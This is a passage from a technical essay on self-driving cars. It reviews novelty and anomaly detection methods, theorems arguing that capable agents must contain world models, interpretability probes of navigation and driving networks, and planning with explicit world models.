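Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a model can rate unfamiliar kinds of image as much more likely than the kind it was trained on. They trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles and measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. New photographs of the same kind needed 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model rated a typical house number as about 2^3,300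 times more likely than a typical animal or vehicle. A model trained on pictures of clothing similarly rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing, and two other types of generative model showed the same failure.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. A simple outcome can be the most likely one and still be strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that a suspiciously high value also counts as odd. The test caught the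 unfamiliar images in several of the earlier cases, but not all. On a road, a plain likelihood score might miss a simple image such as the blank side of a trailer filling the camera's view.

### Distance in feature space

A driving network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, before it chooses an action. A detector can store the features of the training scenes and measure how far a new scene lies from the nearest one:

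score(x) = min_i ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖

Here f(x) stands for the features of the new scene and f(x_i) for those of training scene i. The weakness is that training shapes f to keep what helped with the original task, so two very different scenes can have almost the same features if the differences between them never mattered in training.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods wrongly equate novelty with distance between features or with a model's uncertainty. For example, a network's prediction of which way a human driver would go at a fork may be uncertain even if its training data contain thousands of forks. Larger models, more data and better estimates of uncertainty did not fix this problem, and generative models had fundamental limits of their own.

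*SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) tested 11 anomaly detectors on mostly simulated dashcam video. The anomalies involved how people, animals and objects related to each other, such as a child running away from a parent. The paper measured how often each detector gave a random anomalous frame a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing would get 50%. Two detectors that used feature distance got 37% and 38%, and the best of the 11 got 57%.

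### Surprise at motion

The remaining approach compares predicted motion with actual motion. It is the closest to the argument for world models because it needs a component that forecasts the scene. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes a score based on this comparison, built at Waymo with a network that had learned from real traffic how road users move.

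The network takes in the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of everyone nearby. For each road user, it puts out several possible paths, each with a probability and a margin of uncertainty that widens further into the future. For any given moment, these combine into a probability distribution P over positions on the road. The simplest score is surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(x)

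where x is the position the road user actually reached and P is the forecast made a second or two earlier. Even the most likely outcome gets a surprisal above zero. The researchers therefore introduced a variant, Residual Information, which compares x with the most likely position and is zero when the two coincide:

Residual Information = log(max P / P(x))

Bayesian surprise compares two forecasts instead of a forecast and an observation. The network makes one forecast at time t − h and another at time t, both about the same future moment, t + z. The score measures how much the new information changed the forecast:

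Bayesian surprise = Σ P_new(x) × log[P_new(x) / P_old(x)]

For continuous positions, the sum becomes an integral. Suppose that the old forecast gave a sofa on a truck a 99% chance of staying put and a 1% chance of falling. The sofa shifts, and the new forecast gives 40% and 60%. With logarithms to base 2, the Bayesian surprise is

0.4 × log(0.4/0.99) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.01) ≈ 3.0 bits

and the sofa has not yet left the truck. A car that brakes hard also produces an early signal, because its predicted position changes before its actual position has changed much.

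Bayesian surprise also responds to information that would surprise nobody. Suppose a car on a motorway has its indicator on, and the forecast gives equal chances that it will change lanes and that the driver forgot to switch the indicator off. If the car stays in its lane, the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit. The Waymo researchers designed another measure, Antithesis, that counts only outcomes that were unexpected and have become more likely. It scores this car at zero and the sofa at about 3.5 bits.

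The researchers demonstrated the measures on two recorded events, in which one car suddenly cut in and another stopped abruptly during a right turn. With h at 2 seconds and z at 0.2 seconds, Bayesian surprise and Antithesis both peaked as expected. But the researchers had picked the events for their surprising manoeuvres, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the measures would give false alarms. They add that a car needs a way to ignore irrelevant surprises, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road.

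Motion surprise can also miss new things. As Dinparastdjadid and colleagues point out, an uncertain forecast leaves less room for surprise. If the network cannot predict what a loose horse will do and spreads its forecast widely, almost anything the horse does will fit. A strange object that stays still produces no motion surprise. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, a detector based on errors in predicted video frames scored 45%, slightly worse than guessing, because a child running away from a parent can move just like a child running towards one. The method is therefore better suited to detecting unexpected behaviour by familiar road users than to detecting unfamiliar scenes.

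### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because new scenes are so rare. Let π be the share of scenes that are truly new, H the share of those that the detector catches, and F the share of ordinary scenes that set it off. The probability that an alarm is right is

πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is new, and that the detector flags 99% of new scenes and 1% of familiar ones. Ten million scenes would include 100 new ones, and the detector would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 99,999 of the 9,999,900 familiar scenes, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

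If the car checks one scene per second, it meets something new about once in 28 hours of driving and has a false alarm every 100 seconds. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 scenes. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help much less than it would if errors were independent, because a shadow that looks like an object in one frame usually looks like one in the next.

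A car that braked hard at every alarm would be unusable, and dangerous to anyone behind it. A fleet of 1,000 cars that called a control room each time would make ten calls a second. When one alarm in 1,000 is right, a response is worth making only if it prevents more than 1,000 times as much harm in the real case as it causes in each false alarm. Easing off the accelerator or leaving a larger gap might meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway would not.

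An early warning gives a vehicle time to respond gently. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a detector for an autonomous ship that predicts the ship's next state and checks whether that state is unfamiliar.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to discard unreliable sensor input, which kept simulated cars driving when their sensors failed. However, a high surprise score alone does not distinguish a broken camera from a real sofa in the road, and discarding the input is a poor response to the sofa.

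*AutoAgent0* (2026) checks the plan instead of the scene. A rule-based verifier examines the paths an end-to-end network proposes, and a separate recovery planner takes over if none passes. An unusual scene therefore causes no interruption if the network still proposes an acceptable path.

### Robust imitative planning

An older method uses disagreement to choose a path, without needing an alarm. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks to estimate how likely a human expert would be to drive a given path in a given scene. Their method, robust imitative planning, scores each candidate path by its least favourable estimate and picks the path with the best such score:

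y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

Here x is the scene, y is a path and q_k is the estimate from network k. The full method also rewards paths that lead towards the destination. In this invented example, numbers closer to zero mean that an expert would be more likely to take the path:

| Path | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5 | −12 |
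| Carry on | −9 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −9 |
| Brake in lane | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 |

Network A alone would swerve, while networks B and C would carry on, as would a planner that used the average. The car brakes under the worst-case rule, because no network gives braking a very low probability. In a routine scene the networks mostly agree, so the rule should change the car's behavior little, which avoids much of the disruption from false alarms.

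The researchers trained their networks in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts missing from it:

| Method | Unusual turns completed | Hills completed | Roundabouts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Average of several networks | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst case of several networks | 87% | 88% | 42% |

With only 40 to 70 trials per layout, the differences between the average and the worst case could be due to chance. Both did better than the single network, but even the better of them failed at most of the roundabouts. An earlier system that had passed almost all of a standard simulator test completed only 8% of the roundabout trials, so a good score on familiar roads can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

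Filos and colleagues also looked back at 50 crash scenes for each method. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning four seconds before the crash, but a single network's likelihood score was not. This is more encouraging than Xia and Bouganis's result on photographs, though the unfamiliar scenes all came from one simulator. In an extension, the car handed over to an expert when disagreement was high and learned from the result. Hu and colleagues later used fear in much the same way. The car's success rate rose with more demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warned that such a system can forget what it learned earlier.

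The worst-case rule still picks a bad path if every network scores that path highest. It can also choose only among the paths the planner evaluates.

### Asking a vision-language model

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried to detect odd scenes with vision-language models, which have learned from far more than driving data. Such a model may recognise traffic lights on a lorry as cargo even if no driving recording shows a lorry carrying them.

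*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 30 models, now dated, could identify anomalies in real road images. GPT-5 caught 77% of the anomalies but took 29 seconds per image, and several other models caught fewer than half. One of Google's models improved from 62% to 90% when it had to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather before answering, but this took five queries and about 18 seconds.

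The researchers then used the descriptive method to label thousands of images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a small open model on the result. The small model caught 91% of the anomalies, wrongly flagged about 3% of normal images, and took 0.08 seconds. Half of its test images contained an anomaly. If one scene in 100,000 contained one, about one alarm in 3,300 would be correct. The training and test images also came from the same collection of unusual scenes, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model would detect kinds of anomaly missing from that collection.

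Video has proved harder. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on practice clips for the British driving theory test. The model answered in about half a second and caught 51 of 66 hazards, but it also flagged 84 of 180 normal samples. It was right 60% of the time, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 73% of the time. The paper set a target of at least 80% of alarms being correct and reports that the system met it, but that result came from still images, 79% of which showed road damage. On video, only 38% of alarms were correct. Compressing the model further to make it faster cut the share of hazards caught from 77% to 11%.

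The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answer more than the scene does. Nguyen and colleagues prompted a small model to check frames for anything dangerous or unusual that needed immediate attention, and it flagged all 220 anomalous frames and all 80 normal ones. When they prompted it to predict what people and vehicles would do next, it flagged 27% of the anomalous frames and 43% of the normal ones. The model described the relevant people about equally often in both kinds of frame, so they concluded that it could detect people but not interpret how they related to each other. Larger models might do better.

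A monitor can also check whether the car is doing the right thing, which matters more to safety than whether the scene is odd. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) gave a model the early part of a video and asked it what the car should do. The monitor then compared the answer with what the car actually did. Under this approach, stopping for a stop sign pictured on a billboard is an anomaly, and so is driving on when a fire hose full of water lies across the lane.

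On 235 artificially generated clips, this monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions and flagged 12% of the right ones. The same model without the separate steps caught 54% and flagged 7%. In a variant of the test where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually the more dangerous mistake. The median delay in that variant was 46.9 seconds. A car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre in that time, so the monitor is currently useful for reviewing recordings but not for preventing crashes.

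### Warnings inside the driving network

A car may be able to get warnings from its existing driving network, without a second model. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added a small monitor to three existing end-to-end driving networks without changing how they drove. The monitor reads the networks' internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road. It computes a weighted sum for each element and combines the results into one warning score, giving more weight to the most alarming elements. The researchers trained it on simulated drives to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route.

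The monitor warned of 50%, 73% and 71% of the failures in the three networks, with false alarms in no more than 5% of frames. Warnings came 0.7 to 1.2 seconds ahead on average, counting missed failures as zero. The researchers reported the added computing time for one network, where it was less than 3%. However, they chose these alarm thresholds using the test drives themselves. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the monitor caught 44% of failures on one network, while a simple check for sudden changes in the car's plans caught 60%.

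A 5% false-alarm rate amounts to three seconds of false alarms in every minute, and one second's warning leaves the car little time to respond gently. The monitor detects approaching failure rather than novelty, and a car can fail at an ordinary junction. Approaching failure may still be the more useful signal for deciding when to slow down.

The fourth premise, that learned driving systems lack the abilities people use in rare situations, is therefore too strong when applied to noticing that a scene is new. Disagreement among networks and the networks' internal activity both give some warning of trouble. Pure imitation learning does not specifically train a network to act on this warning, and Liang and colleagues did not show that their networks did. Current systems detect novelty only weakly, and the signal is hard to use. An explicit world model would add a measure of surprise, but the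 same base rates would apply, and the model's forecasts would be least reliable in the scenes it needs to flag.

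## Whether reliable driving already implies a world model

A network trained end to end may hold an implicit world model, since driving well seems to require one. Some researchers have tried to prove that any system that acts well enough in its environment must have learned a model of it. Others have looked for such models inside trained networks and tested whether the networks use them.

### Brake lights in fog

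Suppose that a network learns to drive from recordings of a foggy road. An obstacle lies ahead in 5% of scenes. Drivers in front brake in 90% of those scenes and in 5% of the others. When the network sees brake lights, the chance of an obstacle is therefore

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

When the car sees no others braking, the chance of an obstacle is about 0.6%. If slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and hitting an obstacle a penalty of 25, slowing is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 4%. The best possible rule for these recordings is then to brake when other cars brake, and not otherwise.

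The rule leaves out the fact that obstacles cause drivers to brake. On a road with no other cars, there are no brake lights whether or not an obstacle lies ahead, so their absence is no longer evidence that the road is clear. The chance of an obstacle is back to 5%, and the car should slow down, but a car that follows the rule does not.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that copes with enough changes of this kind must have learned the causes. They consider local interventions, which change one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others. An intervention may force the variable to a fixed value, as the empty road does with the brake lights, or shift an object by two metres. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected score falls below that of the best possible policy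 after such a change.

The proof works by extracting the causal model from the agent's decisions. On the foggy road, a tester wants to find p, the chance of an obstacle when she forces the brake lights off. She tells the car that she has forced them off and that, with probability 1 − q, she has also cleared away any obstacle. The chance of an obstacle is now qp. A good agent carries on while q is small, and switches to slowing down when

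qp = 4%

If the switch comes at q = 0.8, p must be 5%. The tester then repeats the test with the brake lights forced on. If p is again 5%, brake lights have no effect on obstacles. With more tests of this kind, she can work out the rest of the causal graph and its probabilities. The graph shows what causes what.

A car that follows the brake-light rule never switches in these tests, so they reveal no causal model. It also doesn't meet the theorem's low-regret condition, because if the tester puts an obstacle on the road and turns the brake lights off, the car's loss is 25 when it could have been 1.

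For an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, the decisions determine the causal graph and its probabilities exactly, at least for the variables that bear on the score. If the regret is at most δ, each estimated probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where v is the value of a variable, γ(0) = 0, and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the estimated graph. The theorem has exceptions, but a randomly chosen environment has zero probability of being one. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

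The theorem's assumptions fit driving only loosely. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence anything else that affects the score, which is true of labelling an image but not of braking in front of another car. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption, which mainly simplifies their proofs. The theorem also requires low regret under every mixture, which is more demanding because it includes changes that ordinary traffic never produces. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model, but the theorem doesn't show which parts would be missing.

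### Extracting predictions from goals

A later theorem covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is a failure rate. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error of the estimate is limited by

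|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two outcomes in advance. For example, a car on a wet test track might stop before a line 70% of the time when it brakes at a certain point. A tester has the agent driving it press one of two buttons and then make ten runs. If it presses left, it succeeds by stopping in time at most r times. If it presses right, it succeeds by stopping in time more than r times. With r = 6, the left option succeeds only 35% of the time, so a good agent presses right. With r = 7, the left option succeeds 62% of the time, so it presses left. From this switch, the tester can infer that the car typically stops in time in seven of ten runs, so its probability of stopping in time is about 0.7. Longer series of runs give a finer estimate, and the tester never has to look inside the network.

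The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it guarantees that the estimate for the braking runs is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, such as the car behind failing to react, the permitted error is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still be within the bound. The bound would guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true probability only if the agent could handle goals with about 220,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn unlikely transitions, but the dispute in driving is about those transitions.

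They also proved that an agent which pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. It must know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely any outcome is. A driver who brakes because an image is growing too fast may be acting this way.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, that the transition probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A car cannot see behind a parked van, and a wrecked car cannot return to its state before the crash. Driverless taxis also don't accept goals such as stopping late in exactly three runs out of ten. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some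 goals, provided their average performance was good.

Under the 2024 theorem, the agent must have learned more than transition probabilities. These describe what follows what, but they generally don't determine how two things in the same moment are causally related. An agent could predict the next scene on the foggy road without having learned whether obstacles cause brake lights or the reverse. It would need that causal knowledge to cope when someone interferes with the lights.

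### Memory and average performance

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed several of these assumptions. His theorems allow agents that act partly at random, see only part of their surroundings and perform well only on average. They reduce prediction to bets. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions, for example whether a pedestrian will appear if the car drives on. If w is the chance that it bets on the less likely outcome, and m is the distance of the event's probability from one half, then

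δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

Here δ is the agent's shortfall as a share of the best possible success rate. If an event has a probability of 90%, a δ of 5% means that the agent bets the wrong way less than 6% of the time. If the probability is 55%, the same δ allows wrong bets more than a quarter of the time. An agent that performs well must therefore predict clear cases reliably, but its predictions can be poor when the odds are nearly even. These bets show only which outcome the agent considers more likely. To recover the probability itself, a tester has to offer the agent a series of choices between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds.

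By the same reasoning, a capable agent needs memory. Suppose a child walked behind a parked van two seconds ago. The current camera image may be identical to one from a street with no child, but the best bet about the next few seconds is different. If the network's internal state is the same in both cases, it must sometimes bet wrongly in one of them. Nayebi applies this to lasting conditions too. An agent tested on both icy and dry roads must keep track of which it is on whenever that changes the right bet. He compares the internal variables that track such conditions to emotions because they influence many decisions at once, but he does not claim that they involve feeling.

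Nayebi stresses that an agent only has to learn the distinctions that its tests reward. Rare hazards barely affect average regret, just as they barely affect the average loss that networks minimize in training. A good average score in ordinary traffic therefore implies some predictive knowledge of ordinary traffic, but it is little evidence that the agent can predict rare hazards, such as a sofa falling from a truck.

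### Knowledge without a separate component

These theorems support the idea that a sufficiently reliable and adaptable driver must have predictive knowledge, but they do not require a separate component to hold it. Because the proofs use only the agent's choices, their conclusions apply equally to a modular system, a single network and an enormous table of stored responses. An end-to-end network that met the theorems' conditions would therefore already contain the world model that proponents of explicit models say it needs. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses the extracted model to plan.

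Richens and colleagues nonetheless see their result as a reason to build explicit models. They argue that if an agent has to learn a model anyway, engineers may as well train one directly, which also makes planning and inspection easier. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it does not show that an end-to-end network would fail, and the benefits have to be weighed against the effort and computation needed to build and consult a separate model.

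The theorems also don't show that end-to-end training will succeed. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model if its training data don't determine that model. If recordings of the foggy road contain only how often obstacles and brake lights occur together, they can't establish which causes the other. An explicit world model trained on those recordings would face the same difficulty. Both designs would benefit from recordings of empty roads and from footage in which the obstacle is visible before anyone brakes.

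### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers can more easily test whether networks learn such models in practice when the world has a known structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Without providing the map, they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on routes written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some networks trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered, and some on random walks.

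All of the networks learned to navigate. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal.

Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal moves is a weak test. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board.

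They therefore tested whether a network accepts the same onward directions after two routes that end at the same intersection and share a destination, as it should. The network trained on random walks scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this compression test, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone could not explain the first map's flaws.

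In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal turn, either a random one or the one the network rated least likely. A route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of routes that were valid for each probability of replacing a turn.

| Training routes | Forced turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
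| Shortest | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest | Least likely | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Least likely | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Least likely | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

A program with the true map would score 100% however many turns were forced. The networks trained on efficient routes failed after very few forced turns, while the one trained on random walks kept working until most of its turns were forced. Its training routes had covered many more combinations of place and destination. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately.

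### A map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed the conclusion that the random-walk network had an incoherent map. They examined its internal activity instead of reconstructing a map from its routes. For each intersection, they averaged the activity over many rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction in the network's 1,600-dimensional internal space that should indicate that the taxi is at that intersection. On new rides, these directions identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

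The network's activity might reveal the taxi's position without affecting which turns the network chooses. To check, the researchers tried to "teleport" the taxi between two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's activity and added the other's. In 93% of 200 scenes, the network then chose the correct move for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of scenes when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

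They tested for streets in a similar way, by adding an intersection's direction, feeding in a move and recording which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. They also found an internal compass pointing towards the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant places.

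Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the network stores the taxi's position. A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, but the network represents more than 4,500 intersections, mostly within about 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, and activity for one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true position is usually still the strongest. But when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, that signal weakens sharply, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. Such states made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of rides when the researchers repeated the map test. Forced turns often lead to these states.

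Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions, so a network that confuses two of them will often still make a legal turn. It can then recover, because it also uses its record of recent positions.

The reanalysis also casts doubt on the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network's activity placed both routes at the correct shared intersection, including 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still located the starting positions almost perfectly. The low score seems to reflect the difficulty of a long ride more than any error in identifying where the two routes meet.

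This is strong evidence that the random-walk network has learned a mostly accurate map and uses it. The explanation of its failures is less complete. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without illegal moves in the map test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success in their version of the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%.

The original criticism also applies to the networks trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in these networks with at least 90% accuracy, and the networks almost never completed the detour test. This matters for self-driving because recordings of human drivers resemble efficient routes much more than random walks, since people rarely make a series of pointless turns.

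Training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn improved its internal map of the streets but did not make its navigation much more reliable. Researchers trained two small networks on random walks, one with this extra task and one without. They could recover the next intersection from the first network for 95% of the moves they tested, and from the second for 82%. The two networks succeeded on detours at nearly the same rate, 78.5% and 77.5%.

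Manhattan in these experiments has no traffic, and every turn has exactly one result. The researchers also had the true map, so they knew what to look for. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's activity, but Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network or in the probe. The teleportation test largely removes that doubt for positions in Manhattan. For a car, it is harder to tell whether the network represents where other road users are going.

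### Probing networks that drive

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined a network that plans a five-second path from a single front camera. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into simpler features:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the activity, D is a learned list of directions, and z specifies how strongly each direction is present. Most entries in z are zero. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which concerns the same technique in end-to-end driving models, explains that networks often learn more features than they have dimensions, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

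The features fell into groups for left turns, right turns, slow driving and fast driving, and predicted the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive because the network receives the intended route as an input, along with the car's recent motion. Those two inputs alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features, and the camera image, alone or combined with them, accounted for the other 33%.

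The image did affect the plan. In one example, changing a green light to red switched the planned path from driving on to stopping. But when Gagvani and colleagues strengthened individual features that had responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, braking changed in the expected direction only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was 0.17. The tests were open-loop and did not look for predictions of other vehicles' movements, so they show that the network uses the image but offer little evidence of a world model.

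Jeon and colleagues, whose imitating network stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, looked for such predictions. They trained simple probes to predict from a network's activity where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. The probes did better with the network's activity than with its raw input, so the network had computed something about future motion. The improvement was larger for vehicles going straight than for those turning. With more training data, the networks represented distant vehicles less, but among nearby vehicles they did not represent approaching ones more strongly than the rest.

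The researchers then removed other vehicles from the simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier. Both the imitating network and one trained by reinforcement learning left the road more often without other traffic. The networks seem to have relied partly on the presence of other vehicles, as the car in the fog relied on brake lights. The effect shrank with more training data.

To test whether the predictions influence driving, Jeon and colleagues changed the predicted position of another vehicle inside the network. The car's own plan changed in 113 of 181 cases across three networks. Some plans swerved or slowed to avoid a vehicle that the edit had placed in their path, and some improved when the researchers corrected a mistaken prediction. The researchers used another probe to read the plans from the networks' activity and did not let the car drive on after the edits, so the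 effect on collisions is unknown.

These results nearly provide the counterexample that would refute the fourth premise for prediction, since the networks represent future motion and their plans partly depend on it. The main weakness is timing, because the imitating network's signal for the vehicle it was about to hit was faint and scattered until the final second before the collision. At 25 m/s, a car covers 25 metres in that second, little more than half the distance it needs to stop. The network trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar delay, though it crashed so rarely that the researchers had few cases to examine.

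## Planning and training with an explicit world model

An end-to-end network may contain predictions about traffic, but engineers cannot easily extract a prediction of what would happen if the car braked now. With an explicit world model, a planner can predict the result of braking before the car acts. Engineers can also use such a model in training, either to give a driving network an extra task or to generate artificial scenes for it to learn from. So far, the evidence for these two training uses is better than the evidence for planning, although planning is the main appeal of the argument.

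### The planning loop

The planner starts from the current state, s[0], and considers a sequence of actions, such as braking at a certain rate for three seconds. It predicts the state after each action,

s[k+1] = f(s[k], a[k])

and adds up the costs of the predicted states:

J = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[n])

Here f is the world model, a[k] is the action at step k, C is the cost of a state, and n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner repeats this for other sequences and chooses the one with the lowest J. The car carries out only the beginning of that plan, then observes the scene again and makes a new plan. LeCun calls this process Mode-2.

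Suppose the sofa drops from the truck 30 metres ahead of the car, and every vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s. A second car follows 20 metres behind, and a third is in the lane to the left. In a simple hand-written f, the sofa is a box that slides along the road and slows at 6 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.25 seconds and then also brakes at 6 m/s². The penalty for a plan is the square of the closing speed in any collision, plus the square of the car's deceleration to discourage needless hard braking. Hitting the car on the left carries a fixed penalty of 400.

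| Plan | Predicted outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Hits the sofa after 3.2 seconds, closing at 19 m/s | 360 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | Stops 4 metres short of the sofa; the car behind never gets closer than 10 metres | 16 |
| Brake at 7 m/s² | Would stop 37 metres short, but the car behind hits it, closing at 10 m/s | 155 |
| Swerve left | Hits the car in the next lane | 400 |

The planner brakes at 4 m/s². It uses only a general rule about sliding objects and a list of bad outcomes, with no rule about sofas or recording of one. A network that imitates drivers would have to learn how hard to brake from examples.

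The quality of the choice depends on how accurate f is. If the sofa digs into the road and slows at 12 m/s², it stops 56 metres ahead, and a car that brakes at 4 m/s² throughout hits it at about 13 m/s. Replanning reduces this danger. After half a second the car may have noticed that the sofa is slowing faster than predicted, and it can still stop in time by braking at about 6 m/s², though with a higher risk of being hit from behind.

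Planners cannot try every sequence of actions, since five possible actions at each of six half-second steps already give 15,625 sequences. A planner can instead score a smaller set of sensible paths or, if the model and the cost function are differentiable, start from one plan and repeatedly adjust it to lower the predicted cost.

The search favours plans that look good because of a mistake in the model. If f wrongly predicts a clear gap beside the sofa, the search will probably choose the path through that gap. Comparing more plans makes it more likely that the chosen plan depends on such a mistake.

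Relying on a single forecast can also lead to a bad plan. If the sofa is equally likely to tumble left or right, the average of the two outcomes puts it in the middle, where it will not end up. A planner that relies on this forecast might steer around the middle and hit the sofa. It should score each candidate plan against every possible future and average the scores.

### What the model predicts

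The f in the example predicts how tracked objects will move, with each object described by a few numbers such as position, speed and size. A computer can evaluate thousands of plans this way in a fraction of a second. But the perception component must first detect the sofa and add it to the list of objects, and someone must have built into f a reasonable guess at how unknown objects slide.

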